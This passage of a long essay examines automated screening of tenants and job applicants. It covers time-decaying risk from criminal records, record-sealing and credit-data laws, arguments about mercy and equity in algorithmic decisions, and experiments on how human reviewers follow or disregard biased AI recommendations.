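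A result that isn't significant doesn't prove there is no effect, especially here, because only about 120 households had a felony conviction that was five to seven years old. But the estimates fall steadily as convictions age. They are also more likely to be too high than too low, because Warren couldn't account for addiction, mental illness or past evictions, which often accompany a criminal record and can themselves end a tenancy.

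Other facts about a household mattered more than most convictions. A second adult in the home lowered the failure rate by 9 percentage points, nearly as much as a recent felony raised it. Each additional $100 of monthly rent subsidy lowered it by about one point, which supports Mary Louis's complaint that SafeRent's formula ignored her voucher. But about half the households lived in buildings with extensive support services, and Wilder Research's *Criminal background's impact on housing success* cautions that the results may not apply to ordinary commercial rentals.

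### What better modelling can't fix

The falling risk in these studies doesn't prove that anybody changed. In an invented example, 1,000 people get a first conviction. Of these, 300 have a 30% chance of another conviction every year, the other 700 have a 1% chance, and these chances never change. The average risk in the first year is 9.7%. After ten years, nearly all of the 300 have a new conviction, and the average risk among people without one is down to 1.4%. The average fell only because most of the high-risk people left the group without new convictions. Blumstein and Nakamura suggest that high-risk people do leave this group quickly, and that a settled life then lowers the risk of those who remain.

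The difference hardly matters to an employer who only wants a low risk, but it matters a great deal to someone who really has changed. Suppose one of the 300 gives up crime on the day of the conviction, so that their true risk drops at once to 1%. An accurate model would still estimate it at 7.7% after one clean year and 3.0% after five, because it can't tell them apart from people who will reoffend but haven't yet. Completed training and good work in an earlier job can provide evidence sooner, and RAND advises employers to look for both. But some changes never reach a screening company's files. Mikhail Arroyo was hardly able to shoplift after the accident that disabled him, but his report still listed the old charge.

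Evidence of change also requires somebody to take a chance on the person first. A rejected tenant has no new record of paying rent, and a rejected worker gets no reference, so the next application looks as bad as the last. People whom every employer rejects also can't get a performance review, and according to the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, a single review can make employers much more willing to hire people who have been in prison.

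The same gap distorts the models, because developers can't check a score against the conduct of rejected applicants. Warren's study also covers only households that the landlords accepted. Those with serious records may have had other strengths that persuaded someone to accept them, and offences that led to automatic rejection, such as arson, don't appear at all. To fill the gap, a landlord would have to accept some applicants who don't meet the threshold, ideally chosen at random, and see how they do, because more data on accepted tenants wouldn't help.

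Conviction data largely avoid this problem, since courts record new convictions whether or not a landlord rejected the applicant. But rejections may affect who reoffends. The reason employers most often give for avoiding people with records is the law that makes employers liable when an employee does foreseeable harm. *Negligent Hiring* (Pyle, 2026) finds that this law leads to more crime. If that is because it keeps people out of work, a model trained on reconvictions will treat risk that earlier rejections helped to cause as the applicant's own.

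Even a model with complete data would produce only an average for people who resemble the applicant. RAND puts the chance of a new conviction within a year at about 2.2% for a 35-year-old who was convicted of a felony and incarcerated for six months at 30. That is about two people in 100, and the estimate doesn't identify which two. Among 100 of Warren's households with a recent felony, about 27 tenancies would fail, but 17 of those would have failed anyway. A landlord who rejects all 100 to avoid the extra ten failures also turns away 73 households whose tenancies wouldn't have failed. Bushway told the US employment regulator in *Statement of Shawn D. Bushway* (2008) that predictions from criminal records were "modest at best", and that rare, high-risk offenders were particularly hard to predict.

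Using more variables sorts people into smaller groups more accurately, but someone who has departed from their group's pattern in a way no variable captures still gets the group's score. A human reviewer who relies on experience has a similar problem and has far fewer cases to draw on.

### A time term against a wary employer

Blumstein and Nakamura's 2009 article describes a criminology conference in the early 1970s where one speaker opposed putting criminal records on computers because computers didn't understand redemption. Another speaker replied that paper records didn't either, but that computers could be taught. The reply has held up fairly well. A formula that counts the time since an offense credits every applicant for each clean year, even applicants a landlord would have disliked on sight.

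People are often less forgiving. In RAND's *Incentivizing Employers to Hire Ex-Offenders*, only 43 of 100 employers filling an entry-level job would consider someone with one nonviolent felony conviction, even with a discount on a staffing agency's fee. When the agency also guaranteed a replacement worker, the number rose to 73. Many of the reluctant employers therefore seem to have been worried about the consequences of a bad hire rather than opposed to the person. Employers who limit how long a conviction counts have generally picked a round number, such as five or ten years, without evidence.

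Bushway, Vegetabile and colleagues (2022), in *Providing Another Chance*, argue that even an imperfect tool could give people more opportunities than current methods do. Later evidence is encouraging but limited. Chase, Bushway and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Hire*, built a model from the criminal records of people in seven states and found that it predicted reoffending better than some existing approaches, though problems with fairness and practical use remained. Arrests and convictions partly reflect where the police look, and a model built on them will repeat that distortion. The distortion should lessen with time. Blumstein and Nakamura found that the gap in rearrest risk between Black and white people narrowed as the years passed, so a penalty that never fades overstates the remaining difference.

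All this makes a good case for replacing a blanket ban with a model that accounts for time since the last offence, but a weaker case for replacing a reviewer who has the time and authority to look at what the applicant has done since. The model works best for someone whose last offence was ten years ago, while a reviewer may do better with someone who changed last year and can show it. Whether someone who changed that recently deserves a chance even without proof is a moral question that neither kind of evidence settles.

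### Rules that limit old records

Some laws keep old records out of the decision, so nobody has to judge whether the person has changed. Under US credit-reporting law, screening companies generally can't report arrests, eviction suits or unpaid debts after seven years, or bankruptcies after ten. Federal law sets no time limit on reporting convictions, and the other limits don't apply to jobs that pay $75,000 or more. Some states and cities go further. New Jersey, for instance, restricts how far back landlords may look for a given crime, according to a Vox article by Cohen.

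Record-sealing laws remove the record from public view at the source. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied Michigan's law in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020) and found that wages rose by more than 22% within a year of sealing, compared with the person's earlier wage path. But people had to apply, and those who did may have been about to find better work anyway. Only 6.5% of those eligible had their records sealed within five years. "Clean Slate" laws, which Pennsylvania pioneered in 2018, seal eligible records automatically and so should reach far more people.

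The results for broader groups are disappointing. In *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?* (2024), Amanda Agan and colleagues found that removing an existing record didn't improve employment on average, except in work through gig platforms, which often require a clean record but don't interview anyone. They argue that a record hurts people's job prospects early on, and that someone who has spent years in bad jobs or out of work can't easily make up for those years once the record is removed.

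Hiding information can also make employers guess. "Ban the Box" rules stop them from asking about criminal records until late in the hiring process. Arnold Ventures cites studies in which these rules widened racial gaps at the interview stage and reduced employment among young Black men with little education, apparently because employers used race to guess who had a record. Cohen mentions a study that found something similar among Minneapolis landlords after the city restricted background checks. Adding favourable information seems safer. Arnold Ventures describes an Ohio experiment in which certificates of rehabilitation restored applicants' callbacks from employers.

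A sealed or deleted record may also survive in a private company's database. When a German court discharges a bankrupt person's remaining debts, the public insolvency register lists the discharge for six months. SCHUFA, a private credit agency, copied these entries and kept them for three years. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in joined cases C-26/22 and C-64/22 that a private agency can't keep such data for longer than the public register does, and must delete them as soon as possible after that. The court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that a discharge is supposed to let people return to economic life, yet lenders still count it against them. The judges left it to the referring German court to decide whether SCHUFA could hold a copy during the six months.

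The rule doesn't cover everything in SCHUFA's files. A man who had paid three debts up to 21 months late sued SCHUFA for keeping the entries after he had paid and rating his risk of default "very critical". A court in Cologne awarded him €500, but Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the award in December 2025. heise's *Credit data storage* explains that the creditors had reported these debts to SCHUFA directly, so no public register set a time limit. The judges approved of an industry code that generally allows agencies to keep settled debts on file for three years. The period for a single debt drops to 18 months if nothing else counts against the person and the agency learns within 100 days that they have paid it. The court added that people with a particularly strong reason for earlier deletion must be able to make their case.

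These limits deprive lenders of useful information, because old debts do predict new ones. OLG München (2025), a Munich court ruling, found that three years after a person has settled a default, their risk of another is still significantly higher. SCHUFA argues that without such data lenders would make fewer loans and charge more for them. That is plausible, and it means careful borrowers would pay slightly more so that others can start again. The six-month rule on insolvency makes this trade-off explicit. It is based on people's need to be able to rent a home and open an account again, not on an assumption that they are safe borrowers after half a year.

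### Rules that require someone to weigh change

Under the US guidelines for security clearances, officials can still consider an old record, but they must apply a "whole-person" test that weighs favourable as well as unfavourable information. The factors include how serious and recent the conduct was, how old and mature the person was at the time, whether there is evidence of rehabilitation, and how likely the conduct is to recur. For criminal conduct, the specific mitigating conditions include the passage of enough time to make a repeat unlikely, and successful rehabilitation. A person can show rehabilitation through a good employment record, further education, repayment of victims or compliance with probation.

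The guidelines set no number of years, so an applicant with strong evidence of change can succeed before a statistical model would reflect that change. But a cautious official can also decide that ten clean years aren't enough, particularly since any remaining doubt counts against the applicant. The procedure is also slow, and it depends on an investigator gathering evidence that no landlord would collect for a $1,500 apartment. A landlord could still adopt the easiest part, which is to ask applicants with a record what has happened since and read the answer before deciding.

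## Mercy and individual circumstances: what a score leaves out

Asking applicants what has happened since a conviction is useful only if the answer can change the decision. Some of what they write will be evidence about risk, which a better model might have used, and some will be a plea for leniency. People arguing about mercy in automated decisions often treat the two as the same.

### What two popes object to

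The best-known statements of the case for mercy come from two popes. Pope Francis, in his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"* (2023), told a meeting of technologists and church officials in Rome to be cautious about letting algorithms judge people on data about their makeup and past behaviour. He said that nobody should use a person's past to deny them the chance to change, and that algorithms must not exclude compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change".

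*Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a formal letter on church teaching) by Pope Leo XIV (2026), repeats those words and applies them to decisions about employment, credit, public services and reputation. The passage doesn't mention housing or security screening, but most of its argument would apply there too. Leo objects to delegating decisions entirely to software and to systems that exclude people with no possibility of appeal. He wants it to be clear who must justify a decision, answer a challenge to it and repair any harm. He adds that a technology that only classifies what already exists can become an obstacle to growth, because a person's future depends on freedom and relationships and "is not calculable".

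Francis probably meant that a person's past shouldn't settle the matter for good. That is easier to defend than his remark about the past taken literally, which would forbid a landlord to turn away someone who had wrecked their last three apartments. A statistician could agree with Leo's remark about the future, since a risk score gives only an average for a group. The dispute is over whether a landlord may act on that average without hearing from the applicant.

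### Mistakes, equity and mercy

Suppose a widow applies for a $1,500 apartment. She earns enough to qualify and paid her last landlord on time for six years. She has a theft conviction from nine years ago. Her husband died in March, and she missed two credit card payments in the following weeks. The landlord rejects anyone with a theft conviction in the past seven years or two missed payments in the past year. She could object to a refusal in three ways.

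| Kind of objection | What she tells the landlord | Why the landlord might accept her |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken fact | The report says the conviction is four years old, but it is nine years old | The landlord's own rule on convictions doesn't exclude her |
| Equity | The payments came from her husband's account, which the bank froze when he died, and she has since caught up | The rule exists to keep out people who can't or won't pay, and she can and does |
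| Mercy | She is still behind on the card, money is tight, and she has nowhere else to go | The landlord could fairly refuse her, but decides to spare her |

Correcting the date requires no judgement of her character, and better software could do it, but equity does require judgement. The idea goes back to Aristotle. According to Shiner, in *Aristotle's Theory of Equity*, Aristotle's word for it, *epieikeia*, appears throughout the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Tasioulas (2003), in *Mercy*, describes equity as adjusting how a general rule applies so that it does justice in a particular case. Lawmakers can't anticipate every circumstance, and a rule that tried to list them all would be too complicated to guide anyone.

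Equity means taking every relevant fact into account to reach a fair result, while mercy means being lenient even when a harsh result would still be fair. The Roman philosopher Seneca defined mercy as stopping short of what one could deservedly impose, a definition that Nussbaum (1993) takes up in *Equity and Mercy*. Everyday speech blurs the two ideas. President Obama shortened the sentences of many non-violent drug offenders because, he said, the punishment hadn't fitted the crime. Most people would call that mercy, but by Seneca's definition he was correcting a law that was too harsh.

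Most of the people in the earlier cases weren't asking for mercy either. Sergio Ramirez was not the man on the Treasury's list. Mary Louis argued that a formula based on credit history is a poor way to judge tenants whose vouchers pay most of the rent. Calling such claims pleas for mercy weakens them, because a landlord is free to refuse a favour.

### Whether a landlord has anything to forgive

Philosophers who distrust mercy mostly have criminal courts in mind. Jeffrie Murphy, who wrote *Forgiveness and Mercy* with Jean Hampton, posed a paradox. If mercy departs from justice, a merciful judge is perhaps an unjust one, and mercy is a vice, "a product of morally dangerous sentimentality". *Mercy in Context* (Gray, 2024) names several other theorists who reject mercy in criminal justice, and defenders such as Nussbaum and Antony Duff.

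With a landlord there is a further difficulty. The widow stole from someone else nine years ago, so the landlord suffered no wrong and has nothing to forgive. That is true of forgiveness, but mercy doesn't always need a wrong. Tasioulas describes a model, which Kant favoured, based on a creditor who lets a poor debtor off. The creditor has a right to collect the money but no duty to, and the debtor may have done nothing wrong. A landlord who may refuse an applicant but doesn't have to is in much the same position. Murphy's paradox doesn't arise here, because a landlord who has no duty to refuse her does no injustice by accepting her. (Tasioulas himself goes on to defend mercy in the harder case of a judge who does have a duty to punish.)

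However, creditors can give up only their own claims. An owner who accepts a risky tenant risks their own money, but a property manager risks the owner's. If two people want the apartment, giving it to the widow means refusing the other person. Tasioulas reports Ross Harrison's argument that this rules out mercy by the state, because individuals bear the risk of their own leniency, while a government's decisions affect all its citizens.

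Harrison's argument is strongest in security screening. A border officer who lets a doubtful traveller through out of pity risks other people's safety. Equity is more reasonable to expect, because clearing a traveller whose odd route has an innocent explanation puts nobody at extra risk, provided the explanation is true.

### Who gets the exceptions

A letter of explanation has to persuade someone, so a bereaved applicant who writes well, or has a friend who is a lawyer, will probably do better than an equally bereaved applicant who sends a single angry line.

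Mercy has a poor record of fairness. Tasioulas summarises the historian Douglas Hay's account of 18th-century England, where the law made every form of theft a capital offence. On Hay's account, the propertied class used pardons to stop the law from provoking revolt, and each pardon also reminded the poor who held power. Tasioulas replies that pardons could work as propaganda only because people already believed, with some reason, that mercy was good, though that doesn't make the distribution of pardons any fairer.

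Appeals can also make decisions less accurate. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, the law professor Aziz Huq imagines that mostly wealthy parents challenge their children's low grades, and that fallible reviewers give in to them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100 students get low grades, 10 of them wrongly. Thirty appeal, 2 with a good case and 28 without, and the reviewers raise half of the grades in each group. They correct 1 error and create 14, so the number of wrong grades rises from 10 to 23.

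*Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022) argues that automating government decisions can promote freedom and equality, because people no longer depend on an official's discretion. Applicants can similarly depend on a private landlord's discretion. Under the rule on missed payments, the widow has to tell a stranger about her husband's death to get an apartment that a better rule would have given her without requiring her to disclose it. Huq likewise suggests that people claiming welfare, who often face stigma, might find software easier to deal with than an official.

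A landlord could grant exceptions more equally by publishing the grounds for them, such as a recent bereavement or serious illness, and asking every rejected applicant whether any applies. Tasioulas similarly thinks that mercy has recurring grounds, traditionally including a deprived upbringing or sincere repentance, so it needn't be a whim. But once the landlord has written "bereavement in the past year" into the policy, software can check for it. As the landlord treats such pleas more equally, they become more like rules, leaving discretion only for reasons nobody has anticipated.

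### Reasons that nobody foresaw

Those leftover reasons are the basis of the main argument for a human reviewer:

1. Fair treatment sometimes depends on a reason that nobody foresaw when writing the rule.
2. A fixed score can take account only of reasons that its designers foresaw.
3. So someone must be able to hear the other reasons and act on them.

In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider each offender's character and record and the circumstances of the crime. Juries had been refusing to convict murderers when conviction carried an automatic death sentence. But the law tolerates cruder rules where less is at stake, such as a landlord's ban on pets. Both examples come from *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022). The stakes of losing an apartment fall somewhere between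 these two, and depend on what else the applicant can find.

The second step is true of an ordinary formula. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often leave out whatever is hard to quantify, and that this changes the nature of the decision. Designers can add a field for bereavement, but a model also needs past cases to learn from. If 3% of a company's 10,000 past tenants had a theft conviction and 1% had recently lost a partner, and the two were unrelated, only about three tenants would have had both. Their payment records would be almost no help in predicting whether the widow would pay her rent. Cen and Raghavan make the same point about patients, that the more details a model uses, the fewer comparable people it has to learn from.

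The conclusion follows only if hearing people out does more good than harm, and the example of the grades shows that it may not. The "someone" who listens also doesn't have to be a person, if software can now do that.

### A right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan derive a duty for the decision-maker from this argument. Even an accurate rule suits most people but not all, and nobody can tell in advance who the exceptions are. The decision-maker therefore shouldn't presume that the rule suits a particular applicant. A brief check is enough when little is at stake, but the more harm a refusal would do, the more care the decision-maker should take to rule out an exception.

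Cen and Raghavan propose judging the care taken in applying a rule to someone by how far the rule accounts for that person's circumstances, how uncertain the prediction is, and how much harm the decision could do. No amount of information can remove all uncertainty. A student can do better than every similar student before them, and a rule that ignores this holds them responsible for other people's results. To illustrate the role of harm, Cen and Raghavan imagine someone deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even if the prediction used every fact available at birth, hardly anyone would think it certain enough.

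Cen and Raghavan don't reduce this to a formula, but a simple one shows what is at stake. Let p be the chance that an applicant would fail as a tenant, L the landlord's loss if that happens, and H the harm to a good tenant whom the landlord wrongly refuses. If both people's losses count equally, refusing is justified only when

p × L > (1 − p) × H

If H and L are equal, p has to exceed 50% to justify a refusal. If the harm to the applicant is three times the landlord's loss, p has to exceed 75%, and if the harm is a third of the loss, p has to exceed 25%. In Warren's Minnesota study, the estimated failure rate for households with a felony conviction more than seven years old was 15%. On these assumptions, the widow's old conviction wouldn't justify a refusal in any of the three cases. But landlords don't bear H, so they have little reason to count it unless a law makes them. The formula also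 works only if p is known, which it isn't for an unusual applicant.

An applicant who invokes this right doesn't have to show that the rule was wrong in her case. That matters because a rejected tenant can't prove that she would have paid, just as a defendant jailed before trial can't prove that he would have turned up. But she can show that nobody considered whether she might be an exception. The right doesn't guarantee her the apartment or stop landlords from using scores.

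### Huq's case for a better machine

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, thinks that such a right is misdirected. He discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious employee looked into the result and found the error.

Huq does not take this as an argument for human review, though most readers would. He says an error isn't in itself a wrong. Criminal courts use the standard of reasonable doubt knowing that they will convict some innocent people. For Huq, the question is whether the system that judged Taylor was flawed, and if it was, she deserved a better system. Having a person review individual cases would probably increase the total number of errors, and it would take time away from testing the software. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision",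 meaning one from a tool that doesn't rely on flawed training data and that meets the industry's usual performance standards.

People's preference for human decisions can lead to worse results. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which in 2018 gave in to public pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. The people who made the choices after that found far fewer.

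Huq's argument is largely persuasive when the facts in a record are wrong. Better record matching would help everyone in Taylor's position, including people who never complain, while an employee who helps one applicant leaves the matching problem unfixed for the next. But a company can improve its matching and also correct Taylor's file, and complaints like hers are one way to discover that the matching is bad.

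The argument is weaker for equity. A score can be accurate for a group and still be wrong about the widow, because her frozen bank account isn't among its inputs. Huq replies that designers can give a machine evidence about individuals and that people also rely on generalisations. Both points are true, but designers can supply only the evidence that somebody thought to collect.

Huq also concedes that machines don't suit decisions with an ethical component, and he didn't expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Whether that concession applies to a landlord depends on what the landlord is deciding. Predicting whether the widow will pay is the kind of task for which Huq recommends machines. But how much extra risk to accept for the sake of someone who has just lost her husband is an ethical question. A landlord who uses a minimum score also settles that question, by setting the same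 limit for everyone.

### Judges who could be judged

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, give a reason for keeping human judges that doesn't depend on accuracy. They think it matters whether the person judging could one day be in the place of the person being judged, and they suggest that robot judges will be appropriate when there are robot defendants. Jurors know that they too could face a trial, which gives their verdict a "there but for the grace of god" quality.

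*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that this shared vulnerability makes mercy easier, and that mercy can't be automated even in principle. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (UConn School of Law, 2026) summarizes a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February. It makes the more cautious claim that mercy is "far harder to automate" than justice, because mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully explain it.

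Their main example is the criminal jury, and the idea fits some kinds of screening better than others. Recruiters have all looked for work, and many leasing agents rent their homes. But a US official who revokes visas will never need a US visa, and a wealthy owner is unlikely to need a housing voucher. Many human reviewers don't meet this standard, which is an argument for choosing reviewers who have been through the process. Even those reviewers may not be sympathetic, since someone who kept up with the rent after a death in the family could be the least patient reader of the widow's letter.

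Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects that role reversal is valuable because of the ends it serves, and that AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, the prospect of facing the same treatment may restrain a cruel human judge, but a machine might not need that restraint. If so, the role reversal Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe is a safeguard against human failings and gives no reason to prefer human judges.

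### What a language model can do with a letter

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) states that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". This is true of a credit formula, but a current language model can read the widow's letter, connect the frozen account with the missed payments, check that the dates agree, ask for a bank statement, and explain why a rule about unreliable payers fits her badly. Cen and Raghavan wrote in 2022 that most, if not all, data-driven rules had fixed inputs, whereas people could take in new facts. Language models have largely removed that difference. The second step of the argument for a human reviewer therefore fails for language models, which can do much of the work of equity.

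A landlord could separately test whether a model gives such a letter the right weight by submitting the same file in four versions: with no letter, with the widow's letter, with an equally sad letter that doesn't explain the missed payments, and with her explanation in clumsy English. If the ratings are equitable, her explanation should raise the rating by the same amount however well it is written, and the irrelevant letter shouldn't raise it.

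The writing may well affect the decision, however. Models in the résumé experiments favored their own text, so an applicant who drafts the letter with the landlord's model might gain an unfair advantage. Chupilkin's rental experiment can't resolve this, because none of his applicants had missed rent to explain. False letters are also a problem, because anyone can now generate a moving one in seconds, though they would fool human readers too.

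A model has one clear advantage over a recruiter who allows a minute for each applicant: it can read the 250th letter as carefully as the first. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may in time give way to demands for decisions by AI. An applicant who knew that the human alternative was a one-minute glance might already prefer the model.

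But reading a letter doesn't help the applicant unless the reader has the authority to act on it. Mary Louis wrote to human employees, but they said they couldn't override the screening. A landlord could give a language model more power than those employees had, for instance by letting it approve a limited number of exceptions each year. The authority would still belong to the landlord, who could withdraw it.

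Someone also has to answer for the decision, and better software doesn't change this part of Leo's argument. He accepts that empathy can be simulated, but he also worries that political responsibility is lost when nobody answers for who gets excluded. A model can generate a reason for every refusal, though not necessarily the one that produced it. Unlike the model, the company using it can pay compensation, and the manager who chose it can be dismissed. Accountability therefore requires a known person or company that accepts the decision as its own and can change it, but it doesn't require a person to read every file.

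Mercy in the strict sense, at least on the model of the creditor, also requires giving up something of one's own. Only the owner can do that by accepting a risky tenant, because neither a language model nor a salaried leasing agent gives up anything of their own. An owner who tells the software to accept a few applicants a year who fall short is generous, but it is doubtful that this is mercy towards the widow, whom the owner has never heard of. If her account really was frozen and she has caught up, she doesn't need mercy, only a reader who can check her story and has the power to approve her application.

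## What reviewers do when they see the score first

A reviewer with the power to approve the widow's application might well see her score before her letter. On Mary Louis's report, the word "DECLINE" appeared beside the number. In experiments, people's responses to such advice have ranged from near-total agreement with the software to near indifference.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), research in settings such as aviation has found that people act on a system's wrong advice and overlook problems it fails to flag. A car dealer who turns away the wrong Sergio Ramirez makes the first mistake, and a customs officer who lets an unflagged smuggler through makes the second. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to disregard good advice because it comes from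 a machine. Requiring a person to look at the score does not prevent either tendency.

### Why a score is hard to set aside

The first number people see tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Suppose a landlord requires a rating of 65 out of 100, and an employee who read an applicant's file without a score would give it 70 (the numbers are invented). If she first sees a score of 40 and gives it a quarter of the weight, her rating becomes

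0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 40 = 62.5

and the applicant fails. She has read the whole file and relied mostly on her own judgement, so she could honestly say that the software didn't decide the case. Nor has she necessarily made a mistake, because a score may reflect information that she lacks. Her use of it becomes automation bias when she gives it more weight than it deserves, for instance because she knows that it ignores a housing voucher and lets it pull her rating down anyway.

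A score can also affect a decision before anyone reads a file, by changing where the reviewer looks first. Recruiters at the company Jobindex used to start by searching a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Since 2023 the software has shown them a list of recommended candidates before they search, according to *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026). They can skip the list, and whether they do often depends on the industry and how difficult the job seems. This makes the list's effect hard to measure. If recruiters choose different people when they use it, the reason may be that they use it for different jobs.

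Disagreeing with software usually takes more work than agreeing with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably. In Louis's case, agreeing with the score took one email, while disagreeing would have meant reading her references and perhaps phoning her old landlords.

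The evidence on whether time pressure makes this worse is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases, although the AI improved people's performance overall. Time pressure didn't make these errors more frequent, perhaps because there were too few to reveal a difference. It did seem to make them more severe, because hurried participants moved closer to the AI's wrong output.

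Finally, following the score is easier to defend than overriding it. If a leasing agent accepts someone the software rejected and the tenant stops paying, her manager will want to know why. If she rejects someone who would have paid, nobody will find out. So she may follow a score she believes is wrong, and training her to be more sceptical of software wouldn't help. Experiments rarely capture this motive, because their participants have no manager to answer to.

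### Wilson and colleagues' résumé experiment

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) provides the most striking evidence that people follow biased advice. In the study, 528 people in the United States, recruited online, screened résumés for 16 occupations, half of them high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five male candidates. Two candidates were white and two shared another background (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified. Anyone who avoided him had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other, which showed which group they favoured.

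Participants did the first round without advice. In the other three, which came in random order, a simulated AI tool gave unbiased, mildly biased or severely biased recommendations. The mild bias matched preferences the researchers had measured in real language models. The severely biased tool recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the share of the tool's advice that favoured white candidates and the estimated chance that participants picked more white than non-white candidates.

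| Advice | High-status jobs: tool | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: tool | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Mild bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 76% | 70% |
| Mild bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

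When the tool's bias was mild, people favoured its preferred group 70% to 77% of the time, about as often as the tool did. When the bias was severe, they favoured that group 85% to 91% of the time. Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, call this a serious threat to people's ability to decide free of hidden influence.

That reading may be too strong. The four serious candidates were equally good by design, so following the advice never meant passing over a better one. Someone who can't choose between four similar résumés might sensibly use a recommendation to break the tie. Each participant also saw severely biased advice in only one round, which is too few to recognise a pattern, whereas a recruiter who used the tool for months might notice one. But real recruiters often have to choose between similar candidates too, and a tie-breaker that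 always favours the same group would produce the discrimination that a reviewer is supposed to prevent.

The researchers excluded the 345 of the original 2,300 rounds in which participants picked the unqualified candidate, whom the tool never recommended, so the figures also reflect people's more careful decisions.

Distrusting the tool only partly protected people from its bias. Severe bias against white candidates still made people who rated the tool's advice as poor 44.6% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs. People who said the advice was unimportant changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched racial stereotypes, but by 49.3% when it went against them. They may have been on guard only against the kind of prejudice they expected. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so further research would need to confirm these results.

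The researchers also tested whether taking an implicit-association test before screening could reduce bias. The test asks people to sort words or pictures by pressing keys, and measures how much faster they are when, say, white faces share a key with high-status words. Some employers already use such tests in bias training. Participants who took one first were up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect overall, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's scores on the test didn't predict their choices, so if the effect is real, it may come from being reminded of stereotypes. It is also much smaller than the effect of severely biased advice, and the researchers didn't check whether it lasts beyond the session.

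### The Joint Research Centre's experiment with professionals

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested people who make such decisions for a living. The team, mostly from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, first recruited members of the public in Italy and Germany to serve as the "applicants" and had them do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a sum of money that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back to the lender.

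In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals then chose between 12 pairs of applicants. They earned more if an applicant they had chosen did many sums or repaid generously. About a third of them decided alone, and the others got advice from one of two kinds of model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly, while the "fair" kind used neither. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic kind that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

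The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory advice as the fair advice, so EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination. They didn't follow either model very much, though. Even when the model put one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice, but they earned no more than colleagues who received none. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

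Yet even this weak influence changed which group benefited. Without advice, the professionals favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, and with the generic model they favoured men. The generic model also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one didn't reduce nationality bias. Advice that changes only one choice in 20 can still tilt the overall result, because it always pushes in the same direction while many of the reviewers' other reasons cancel out. An employer that saw its staff constantly overriding the software might wrongly conclude that the software's bias was harmless.

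The professionals also had their own biases. Before making any choices, they said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and these preferences affected their decisions about as much with either model as with none. In later interviews, 13 of them described their role as representing their employer, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override the software and feedback on how their decisions turned out. This fits the idea that people follow whatever they can most easily defend to their employer, whether or not that is the score.

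The experiment put the reviewers at a disadvantage by showing them only the six facts about each applicant that the generic model used, with no letter to read and nobody to phone. They told the researchers that their strength was assessing a candidate's particular situation, but they had no chance to show it. The experiment therefore tests a reviewer who has no more information than the software, like a leasing agent who sees only a score and a form, and its results are weaker evidence about a reviewer who could read the widow's letter.

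### Why the two experiments disagree

Wilson's participants mostly followed the tool, while the European professionals mostly didn't. The professionals knew about the bias, had money at stake and chose between applicants who really differed. Wilson's volunteers had none of these reasons to resist the tool. But the experiments differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

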